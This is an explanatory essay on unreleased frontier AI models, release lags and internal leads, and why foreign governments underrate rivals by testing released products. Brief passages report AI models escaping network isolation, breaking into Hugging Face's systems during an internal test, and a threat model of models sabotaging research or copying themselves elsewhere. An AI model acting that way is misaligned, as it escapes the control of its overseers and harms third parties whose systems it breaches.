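# Unreleased AI models and the assessment of another state's AI capability

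## What unreleased models are and why a foreign observer misses them

An unreleased AI model is a trained system that its developer uses, tests or stores without offering it to the public. The companies that build the strongest systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Meta, hold each new model for some time before customers get it, and some models never reach customers at all. Governments want to know how strong other countries are in AI, for reasons ranging from trade policy to military planning. A government that judges a rival by trying its companies' products, which is the obvious method, will underestimate the rival if the companies' best model is unreleased.

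### The stages of a model's life

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining. The developer takes a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, makes it predict the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each wrong guess. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The developer saves snapshots along the way and usually keeps special variants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such variant, a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it refuses nothing.

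Internal use begins when a developer gives a snapshot to its own staff and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A model used only in this way is an internal model. GPT-4 was one for about six months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a wider definition, which includes any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or the production of training data, even when customers can use the same model. The wider definition suits a safety regulator, but a foreign government needs the narrower one because it can usually get access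 to any model that customers can use.

The next stage, which many models skip, is restricted release, in which the developer gives access only to chosen partners or vetted users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it offered only to organisations that maintain important software. General release follows when the public or any paying customer can use the model, which then counts as released. Anthropic has used both kinds of release for the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners.

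Most released models run on the developer's own servers, and customers send requests to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, calls this hosted access. A developer can also make a model open-weight by publishing its parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, described in Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), are open-weight models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

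Anthropic says in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains and evaluates many exploratory model versions that it does not intend to release. It still uses one of these, Model 2, for a great deal of its in-house work.

Outsiders learn about such models from the developer mostly through two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports its tests and risks. The card for Mythos Preview was the first that Anthropic published without putting the model on general sale. A risk report is a periodic, company-wide document on the dangers of a developer's models, including internal ones. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the edition of 14 August 2026 revealed Model 2. That edition covers the period to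 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so its information was already about a month old when it was published.

### Release lag and internal lead

Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its general release, so it is fixed once the model is out. GPT-4's was about six months. Internal lead is how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best released model at a given moment, in capability or in months, and it can change from one day to the next.

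Suppose a company starts using model A in January and releases it in April, and starts using a stronger model B in March. A's release lag is three months. The internal lead is A's margin over the older public model in January and February, jumps in March when B becomes the company's best model, and falls in April to B's margin over A. If the company never releases B, then B has no release lag, yet it may account for the whole internal lead for a year. An observer can only collect release lags from released models, so the sample leaves out models like B, which matter most to the internal lead.

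The same release delay also hides more capability when progress speeds up. If capability rises by *r* points a month, holding a model back for *L* months leaves the public roughly *r* × *L* points behind. If *r* doubles, a three-month delay hides twice as much. Buck argues similarly in *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, that two months of inside information could be worth far more in a period of very fast progress than it is now.

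One way to measure a lead in capability is by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. If a company sells a model with a two-hour time horizon and has an unreleased one with a four-hour time horizon, its internal lead is one doubling.

The released-model gap is the number of months by which one country's best released models trail another's. If a Chinese model released in September is as capable as an American one released in March, the gap is six months. Comparisons of the United States and China usually measure this gap, which excludes internal models.

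### Why developers keep models inside

Often a model is unreleased because testing is not finished. Before a launch, the developer evaluates the model, gives it to outside testers and fixes faults, while its own staff already use an early version. This explains a delay but not a decision to withhold a model permanently. Buck's impression is that companies now release most models fairly soon after training and evaluation end.

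A more serious reason for withholding a model is that it may be dangerous. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution, and the model proved harmless, as the blogger thezvi recalls in *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic had more concrete evidence when it kept Mythos Preview from the public, because the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during tests. By November 2026, staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. The underlying Axios report draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who did not describe any decision.

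Some models go unreleased because they cost too much to serve. Drafts that leaked from Anthropic in March 2026 called the coming model "very expensive for us to serve" and said the company would make it more efficient before any general release, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). An older case is Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic trained in 2024 and did not release when observers expected it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* collects the conflicting accounts. Bloomberg reported that the model improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted, but SemiAnalysis wrote a month later that it had performed well, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was good.

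Competition gives companies reasons both to withhold models and to release them. Selling a model gives rivals access to it, and Charnock and colleagues note that even disclosing details of internal models could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. But a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to one that does not. Buck thinks this second pressure has been winning and is now too strong for OpenAI to hold back a leading model for seven months, his estimate of the time between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release. He expects the pressure to withhold to win again if one company gets solidly ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its own research.

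An internal model is valuable even without customers because it can write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal versions that can read a company's private code and launch training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do. They call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, since what a company does with its models today shapes what it can sell later.

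A developer can also use an unreleased model as a teacher by training a smaller model to imitate it, a process called distillation. At each point in a text, the student learns from two targets. The hard target is the word that comes next. The soft target is the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, which carries more information because it also shows which wrong answers were nearly right. The student's training error is a weighted sum of its errors on the two targets, and Meta used a version in which the weights shift during training. Meta's teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters, compared with 400 billion for its student Maverick. According to Meta, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several mathematics and science benchmarks. When Meta made Maverick and Scout available for download in April 2025, it was still training Behemoth and had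 not released it. Foreign laboratories could therefore examine the students directly but had to rely on Meta's claims about the teacher.

### Where the concern comes from

The concern about unreleased models took its present form in two texts from early 2025. Both were about safety and domestic oversight, and they mention rival states only briefly, mainly as possible thieves.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that testing a model just before its public launch comes too late to prevent some serious harms. Most safety policies at the time centred on such tests. METR grants that this approach makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, where the main risk falls on the user. But a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves may steal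 the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, or the model itself may pursue goals its makers did not intend, during training or internal use, and sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a model from sale, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company has them. METR therefore asks for tests before widespread internal use at the latest, along with forecasts of capability before training, better security and monitoring, and more disclosure. It also concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft.

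Later events have supported the part of this that sounded most speculative. An internal OpenAI research model broke through its network isolation, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI now assesses risk at several stages of development. This is close to what METR had asked for.

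In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research forecast that the most capable AI systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. They argue that researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers at an AI company, and that AI is becoming able to do their work. A company that could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions would gain more from using its model than from selling access to it. They also argue that if the first company to reach human-level general AI can take most of the market, selling a very strong model helps its competitors, and so does telling them about it. Both arguments imply that a company will sell less of its best work and say less about it.

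The "first" in this claim is nearly true by definition, since every model exists inside a company before it exists outside, so the interesting questions are how long the internal lead lasts and how large it is. "Only" is a real prediction, and Apollo had thin evidence for it, as its report admits. GPT-4, which was held for six months before release, is a solid case. Voice Engine, an OpenAI system that imitates voices, was complete in late 2022 and stayed out of public view until early 2024, but Stix and colleagues attribute that delay to caution. Their case from Meta is a tool that writes software tests. They also cite Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose declared plan is to sell nothing before superintelligence, but a plan is weak evidence of what a company will do. Model 2 has since given the forecast its best support, though that support is modest because Anthropic's report describes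 a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Fable 5 is evidence against the forecast, because Anthropic found a form in which it could sell a model it considered dangerous.

### What released products can tell a foreign government

Kwon and Casper describe why internal use is hard to see. When a product is on the market, users report on it, researchers measure it, journalists write about it and competitors study it, whether or not its maker wants them to. A model used only internally gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper had domestic regulators in mind, who can at least ask for a law that compels disclosure, which a foreign government cannot do.

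It can still conclude something from the products. Call the capability of a country's best released model *P* and that of its best internal model *I*. *I* cannot be lower than *P*, because a developer can always use what it sells. Released products therefore give a lower bound on capability. The distance above the bound, *d* = *I* − *P*, is the internal lead of the country as a whole, and nothing in the products reveals it. For two countries A and B the arithmetic is:

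*I*(A) − *I*(B) = [*P*(A) − *P*(B)] + [*d*(A) − *d*(B)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two countries' released models. It equals the true difference only if both countries have the same internal lead, meaning that their unreleased models are equally far ahead of their released ones. Suppose B's released models trail A's by six months. If A's internal lead is four months and B's is one, B is nine months behind. If A's internal lead is one month and B's is four, B is three months behind, although the released models are the same.

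Testing a released product also gives a looser lower bound on capability than it appears to, because safeguards limit what the tester can get out of the model. A foreign laboratory that examined Fable 5 would therefore underrate the underlying model in biology and cybersecurity, the fields a defence ministry cares about most. Testing an open-weight model gives a tighter bound, because the tester can retrain it until it stops refusing, but the results still reveal little about any teacher model it was distilled from.

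Buck offers a guess at a quantity related to *d*. He thinks access to an AI company's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the staff he has asked tend to give similar figures. He is unsure of the number, which covers everything an employee learns, not only capabilities. He also talks to people at these companies all the time, so a foreign government without such contacts starts out knowing less than he does.

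## How long models exist before the public gets them

Calculating release lag requires a starting date and the date of general release. The release date is public, but developers seldom announce when their staff began using a model. When they describe the period before a release, they may count from the end of pretraining, the end of all training or the first day of internal use, which can be months apart.

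### The dates that are known

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and Buck counts the seven months between those dates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) repeats OpenAI's own account, which mentions six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The two figures are compatible because Buck counts from the end of pretraining.

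Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to date because Anthropic released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, between January and April 2024. The lag was two to five months if he meant the June model, and six to nine if he meant the October one. He also didn't specify whether "training" meant pretraining alone.

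Buck's longest case is o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. He counts ten months between November 2023, when the project behind it, known as Q*, already existed, and o1's release in September 2024. Some of that time probably went into the research that turned a promising method into a usable model, so ten months may overstate how long o1 itself existed before its release.

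The most exact dates are for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports in the system card that it gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check of the model's behaviour, the first time it had run such a check before wide internal use. Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence 30 days later, on 26 March, after a leak of draft documents. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after first internal use, and gave access only to partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites this case and puts the usual period of internal use before a possible release at "weeks or months".

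The 24-hour review also shortens the measured lag between first internal use and public release, because it delays internal use of a model that already exists. A one-day delay hardly matters, but a longer one would.

The time between development and release can be only loosely bounded for OpenAI's 2026 models. According to SmarterX, a firm that produces an AI podcast, the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud by about the end of March, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff to expect a "very strong model" within weeks. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-5.6, reportedly entered internal testing on 30 April and was probably on sale by July. That month, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. MacRumors (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model", which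 implies that Sol was already out. GPT-5.6 was therefore released at most about three months after internal testing began.

The existence of GPT-6 Astra, a different model from the two in the Hugging Face attack, became widely known on 7 August through Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later explained that the company had concluded that day that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

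Astra's lag was at least 27 days, and almost certainly longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack had already interrupted some of Astra's training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also introduced a mandatory behaviour test and a period of restricted staff access before wider internal use. "First internal use" could mean the start or the end of that restricted period.

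Two more models from 2026 exist but have not been released. Anthropic's Model 2 was in use by mid-July, and the company has no plans to sell it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

| Model | Earliest known date | Restricted release | General release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
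| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended August 2022 | None known | March 2023 | 6–7 months |
| o1 | Project existed by November 2023 | None known | September 2024 | Up to about 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January–April 2024 | None known | June or October 2024 | 2–5 or 6–9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | None (42 days to partners) |
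| GPT-5.5 ("Spud") | Pretraining ended by late March 2026 | None known | By July 2026 | At most about 4 months |
| GPT-5.6 | Internal testing, 30 April 2026 | None known | Probably by July 2026 | At most about 3 months |
| Model 2 | In internal use by mid-July 2026 | None | None planned | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Under assessment by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Days later | At least 27 days |
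| GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests by September 2026 | None | Shelved | None |

Several other models almost certainly belong in the table but lack a starting date. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, for example, that Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them. A model must have existed for at least as long as outside testers had it before launch, so their testing periods give a minimum. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these periods but warns that many developers never disclose them, so the known ones may not be typical.

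### How long the public takes to catch up

Catch-up time is the right measure for Mythos Preview, rather than release lag, because Anthropic never put the model on general sale. It runs from a model's first internal use until some released model can do what it does, so it can be worked out even for a model that never comes out. A foreign government would also care more about when it could buy any equally good model than about when it could buy that particular one. If the developer releases the model unchanged, the catch-up time cannot be longer than the release lag, and a stronger product from a rival can make it shorter.

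Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described that day as the most capable model it had trained. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 outside the fields where its safeguards apply. The public therefore had a Claude model at least as good as Mythos Preview, in most fields, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. Another company may have released an equally capable model sooner, but only a common set of tests could show that, so 105 days is an upper limit on the delay for American products as a whole.

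The catch-up time was longer in cybersecurity. Filters in Fable 5 detect cybersecurity requests and, in Anthropic's apps, pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 gave its buyers much weaker cybersecurity abilities than Anthropic's staff had been using since February. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to vetted testers. If no other release had matched Mythos Preview by then, the catch-up time in cybersecurity was already more than six months.

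Fable 5 also has filters for work on frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it worries that the model could speed up other developers. Tests of Fable 5 will therefore understate how much the underlying model helps Anthropic build the next one, an ability that strongly affects future progress.

Companies may also sell a weaker version of their best model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expects developers to keep their large models unreleased, partly because rivals could distil them, and to offer customers cheaper models distilled from them. Releasing a distilled model would not end the original's catch-up time, even if the two shared a name.

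### Models that never enter the average

Any average of release lags is too low because it leaves out shelved models. Suppose a company began using ten models a year ago, released eight of them after two months each and shelved the other two. The average lag of the released models is two months. But all ten have spent an average of (8 × 2 + 2 × 12) / 10 = 4 months out of public reach so far, and that average will rise for as long as the other two stay unreleased. Three of the nine models in the table are likewise unreleased.

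The remedy is to record a shelved model as "at least twelve months" instead of leaving it out. The exact average then can't be calculated, but the median of the ten models is still two months, and it stays there as long as the company releases most of its models. A low median can therefore be accurate but misleading about the best model, which may be one of the two the company has not released.

Very recent models introduce another bias. Data on release lags collected at the end of November 2026 could include a model that entered internal use in early September only if its developer had released it within three months. Models from the same month with longer lags would be missing until their release. Lags for the newest models will therefore look short even if typical lags have not changed.

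The average also leaves out some models because they are strong. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of how well it could attack software. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies worry about this kind of model. But most of the exploratory versions that Anthropic keeps internal alongside Model 2 are presumably of little interest to a foreign government.

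Companies may withhold more of their important models in future. Of the 20 researchers in *AI Researchers' Views* who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample was small, and most of the models in question did not exist yet. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* also says that some important systems may never be released, for much the same competitive reason that Stix and colleagues gave.

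### How often a stronger model is waiting

Even a short lag between internal use and release can mean that a better unreleased model exists most of the time. Suppose a developer starts using a better model every three months and releases each one two months later. If model A enters internal use on 1 January, the public gets it on 1 March and has the company's best model until model B enters internal use on 1 April. The company therefore has a better model than the public does for two months out of every three.

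If a company develops a new model every *T* months and releases each one *L* months later, it has a better model in reserve for *L*/*T* of the time when *L* is less than *T*, and all of the time otherwise. With a four-month lag and a three-month cycle, it would have two models in reserve for a third of the time.

Anthropic had a better model than the ones it sold on at least 135 of the 171 days from 24 February to 14 August 2026, or 79 per cent. Mythos Preview was ahead of the Claude models on sale, at least in cybersecurity, for 105 days, from 24 February to 9 June. Model 2 was in use by 15 July, at least 30 days before Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August, and Axios quotes Anthropic's finding that it was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks.

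OpenAI's record is less complete but similar. GPT-5.6 was in testing at the end of April, the unnamed pre-release model existed in July, and Astra followed in August. On 28 August, six days before Astra's release, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was in testing in September.

In November, OpenAI itself published evidence of another model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's internal perplexity scores for its base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

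*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a chart that runs from GPT-3.5 through GPT-6.2 Astra to one internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that internal model.

This gap can't be reliably converted into months. The chart places models by release date or evaluation date, and the two can differ by the whole release lag. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost alike despite being nearly three years apart, so the same chart would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. He also notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and that Toby Ord, a researcher who writes on AI progress, suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. The chart is still good evidence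 that OpenAI had a better unreleased base model on 22 November.

### From months to capability

If time horizons double every *D* months, a lead of *m* months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*m*/*D*). With a doubling time of four months, a two-month lead multiplies it by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and a six-month lead by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A company that sells a model with a ten-hour time horizon would then have an internal model with a time horizon of about 14 hours if its lead is two months, or 28 hours if its lead is six months.

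These factors are averages over a smooth trend, but models arrive in steps. In the three-month cycle described above, each new model has a time horizon 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times that of its predecessor. The internal lead is a factor of 1.7 for two months, and there is no lead in the third month, so the lead averages a factor of 1.4.

The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put it at 89 days for models since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to a fifth. Later estimates from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, were both close to four months. At METR's two doubling times, a two-month lead multiplies the time horizon by 1.6 or 1.2, which is a tolerable spread, but a six-month lead multiplies it by 4.1 or 1.9.

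The uncertainty is greatest for the newest models, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, and Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A four-month doubling time for models beyond Mythos Preview therefore assumes that an earlier trend has continued.

METR also plots models by release date, so its trend shows progress in publicly released models. If release lags have shortened, internal progress has been somewhat slower than the chart suggests. For example, if the lag fell from seven months for a model released in March 2023 to three months for one released in March 2026, the releases would be 36 months apart, but the models would have become available inside their companies 40 months apart. A public doubling time of 4 months would then correspond to an internal one of about 4.4 months.

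At four months per doubling, Mythos Preview's 105-day head start over Fable 5 comes to a factor of 1.8. But Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, so this estimate probably understates the model's lead over the products on sale that spring.

### The six-month guess

In 2026, the lead of internal models over ordinary releases looks shorter than the six months or so that people who follow the industry often assume. GPT-5.6 took about three months at most to reach the public, and Anthropic's customers caught up with Mythos Preview, outside the filtered fields, in three and a half. Buck's broader estimate of 2.5 months is closer to these figures. Six months fits the older cases better, since GPT-4 took six or seven months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took between two and nine.

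The tools that engineers at these companies use are another reason for doubt. If OpenAI's internal models were six months ahead at everything, its engineers would have little use for Claude Code, the programming tool that Anthropic sells to the public. This argument is suggestive at best, because an internal model can be strong but slow, costly or unfinished, and Anthropic may have been ahead in programming.

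Six months is more plausible for a single skill. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but that did not make it the model OpenAI's staff wanted for everyday work. Hacking may be similar, because developers now deliberately filter it out of their products.

The 2026 dates do not rule out a lead of six months or more in general ability. Only a minimum lag is known for Astra, and no lag can be measured for the shelved models because they were not released. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are "far more capable" than public ones, which could mean three months of progress or a year.

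Some writers on AI safety warned of ever longer periods of internal-only use, while others replied that the lag had been steady or shrinking. Buck agrees with the second group and attributes the trend to competition. The table supports this view for released models, since no known lag from 2026 approaches o1's ten months. But this support is weaker than it seems, because the table is still missing 2026 models that are slow to be released, and companies now run longer checks before internal use begins.

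By mid-2026, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic and Meta also had unreleased models before 2026, including Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth, but there is no comparable evidence that staff relied on those two every day. The typical lag before release and the lead of the best internal model over public ones can move in opposite directions, and may have done so in 2026.

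Safety measures could lengthen the lag again. OpenAI has introduced extra requirements that may slow future releases, a spokesperson said in the report that Business Today summarises, and Anthropic says it may hold models back even at a commercial cost. The effect on a foreign observer depends on when the delay comes. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of one recent model to improve its security, which delayed the model for its own staff as well as the public. A delay after training leaves the staff with a model that nobody else has. OpenAI delayed both the training and the release of Astra in the summer of 2026, when it paused some of the training for two weeks and then held up the release while it strengthened the safeguards.

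## What developers disclose about models they have not released

In 2026, the amount developers published about models they had held back varied widely. Anthropic published a book-length document about Claude Mythos Preview but only a few figures on Model 2. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### A full system card for a model the public could not use

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a system card of about 245 pages. Anthropic said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while working on the next models for general sale. The tests cover programming, mathematics, scientific questions, web research, desktop computer use, hacking and biology. Anthropic checked for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training text and inflate its score. The card also lists research tasks on which the model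 did worse than the company's own scientists and engineers.

Anthropic compared the unreleased model throughout with Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest earlier model, and reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic judged the gap between the two models to be larger than the gap between earlier releases.

The size of the improvement from one model to the next differs by field. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April the company used almost the same sentence for Mythos Preview but changed "hours" to "hours or days". In a trial on virology protocols, which are instructions for laboratory work with viruses, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared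 with 6.5 for people using Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. Opus 4.6 therefore reduced failures by 5.1 compared with the internet alone, and Mythos Preview reduced them by a further 2.2, a modest improvement.

Mythos Preview differed sharply from earlier Claude models in hacking. SiliconANGLE describes it as the first language model able to find severe software vulnerabilities automatically in large numbers. A foreign ministry would have learned more by comparing the model's abilities field by field than by reading only that it was a "leap".

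The risk of hacking was also the main reason for the restricted release, because the skills that help defenders find flaws in their own software would help attackers just as much if anyone could buy access to the model. Anthropic's terms limit its partners to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic writes in a footnote to the card that its decision against a general release does not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook on catastrophic risk. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model generally. The policy would therefore have let Anthropic sell the model, and the company withheld it at its own discretion. This matters to a foreign observer because another developer with the same test results and similar rules could have sold the model, or kept it and published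 nothing.

Outsiders had more reason to believe the card's claims about hacking than its claims about mathematics or general programming. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and chose which to report, but the partner organisations had access to the model and would have noticed fairly quickly if it could not find flaws in their software. Their terms confined them to security work, so the other claims had no such check at first. Outsiders could test those claims only indirectly, from June onwards, when Anthropic put the closely related Fable 5 on sale.

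In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, seven weeks after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concluded that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Readers of the card could therefore learn that Anthropic had a better model than the one it was selling to the public. The statement did not give the size of the difference, although the Mythos Preview card included some of the figures for it.

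### Products that are weaker than their models

Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, passes hacking questions to the older Opus 4.8. It does the same with certain requests about biology, chemistry and model distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to Opus 4.8.

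The effect on a foreign tester is easy to calculate. Let *M* be the score that the underlying model would get on a test, *O* the score of the older model, and *f* the share of questions that set off the filters. If the two models do equally well on filtered and unfiltered questions, the tester measures:

observed score = (1 − *f*) × *M* + *f* × *O*

Suppose *M* is 80 per cent, *O* is 50 per cent, and the filters catch a share *f* of 40 per cent of the questions. The tester records 68 per cent and underrates the model by 12 points. Cautious filters increase *f*, which lowers scores even on science tests that contain nothing dangerous.

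A tester who can see which questions the older model answered can drop them and measure the newer model's performance on the rest. On the filtered questions, the tester measures only the older model's performance, and more testing won't change that. Anthropic confirms in its card for the two models that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where the filters trigger.

This correction works only if the developer tells users when a filter has acted. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave weakened help with machine-learning research without telling users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. After sharp protests from researchers and developers, Anthropic changed the product so that it either refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user in both cases.

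A foreign laboratory that tested the launch version of Fable 5 on AI research could have recorded a mediocre result and had no reason to doubt it. The company's weakening of the model soon became public because customers who knew or suspected what the model could do complained. A company whose customers never noticed would not have faced that pressure. A disappointing result from a foreign product in a sensitive field is therefore weak evidence that the country that made it lacks the ability.

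Developers also make versions that refuse less than the public product. Anthropic's February report has sections on a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and on Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for government customers. The underlying abilities may be the same, but users of such a variant can use more of them. A state that assesses a rival from the public product would then underestimate the tool the rival's officials use.

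### Model 2

Anthropic's 186-page August report covered two unreleased models under placeholder names. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas. The report gives no prices and no full set of benchmark results like the one in the Mythos Preview card.

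The most informative figure comes from Anthropic's own test of how well a model can stand in for its researchers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, Mythos Preview 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5 50.3 per cent. Model 2 was 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, the model underlying Anthropic's best public product at the time.

Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower on this test than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Either Mythos Preview was better at this kind of work, or the test is noisy. If the test is noisy, some of Model 2's lead may be noise too.

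How noisy the test's scores are depends on how many tasks it contains. If it has 200 separate tasks and the score is the share the model completes, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points. A drop of 4.5 points would then be within ordinary chance variation, while a gain of 12.5 points would be two and a half standard errors and probably real. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, and even Model 2's gain of 12.5 points could be luck.

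Model 2's advance was much smaller on a broader measure, Anthropic's own fork of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on it, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. He suspects that the figure is too low, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give general skills to a model meant for internal work. That is plausible, but then both results could be accurate, since the index measures general ability and the other test measures research. Because the fork is private, outsiders cannot simply place Model 2 on Epoch's public ranking beside other countries' models.

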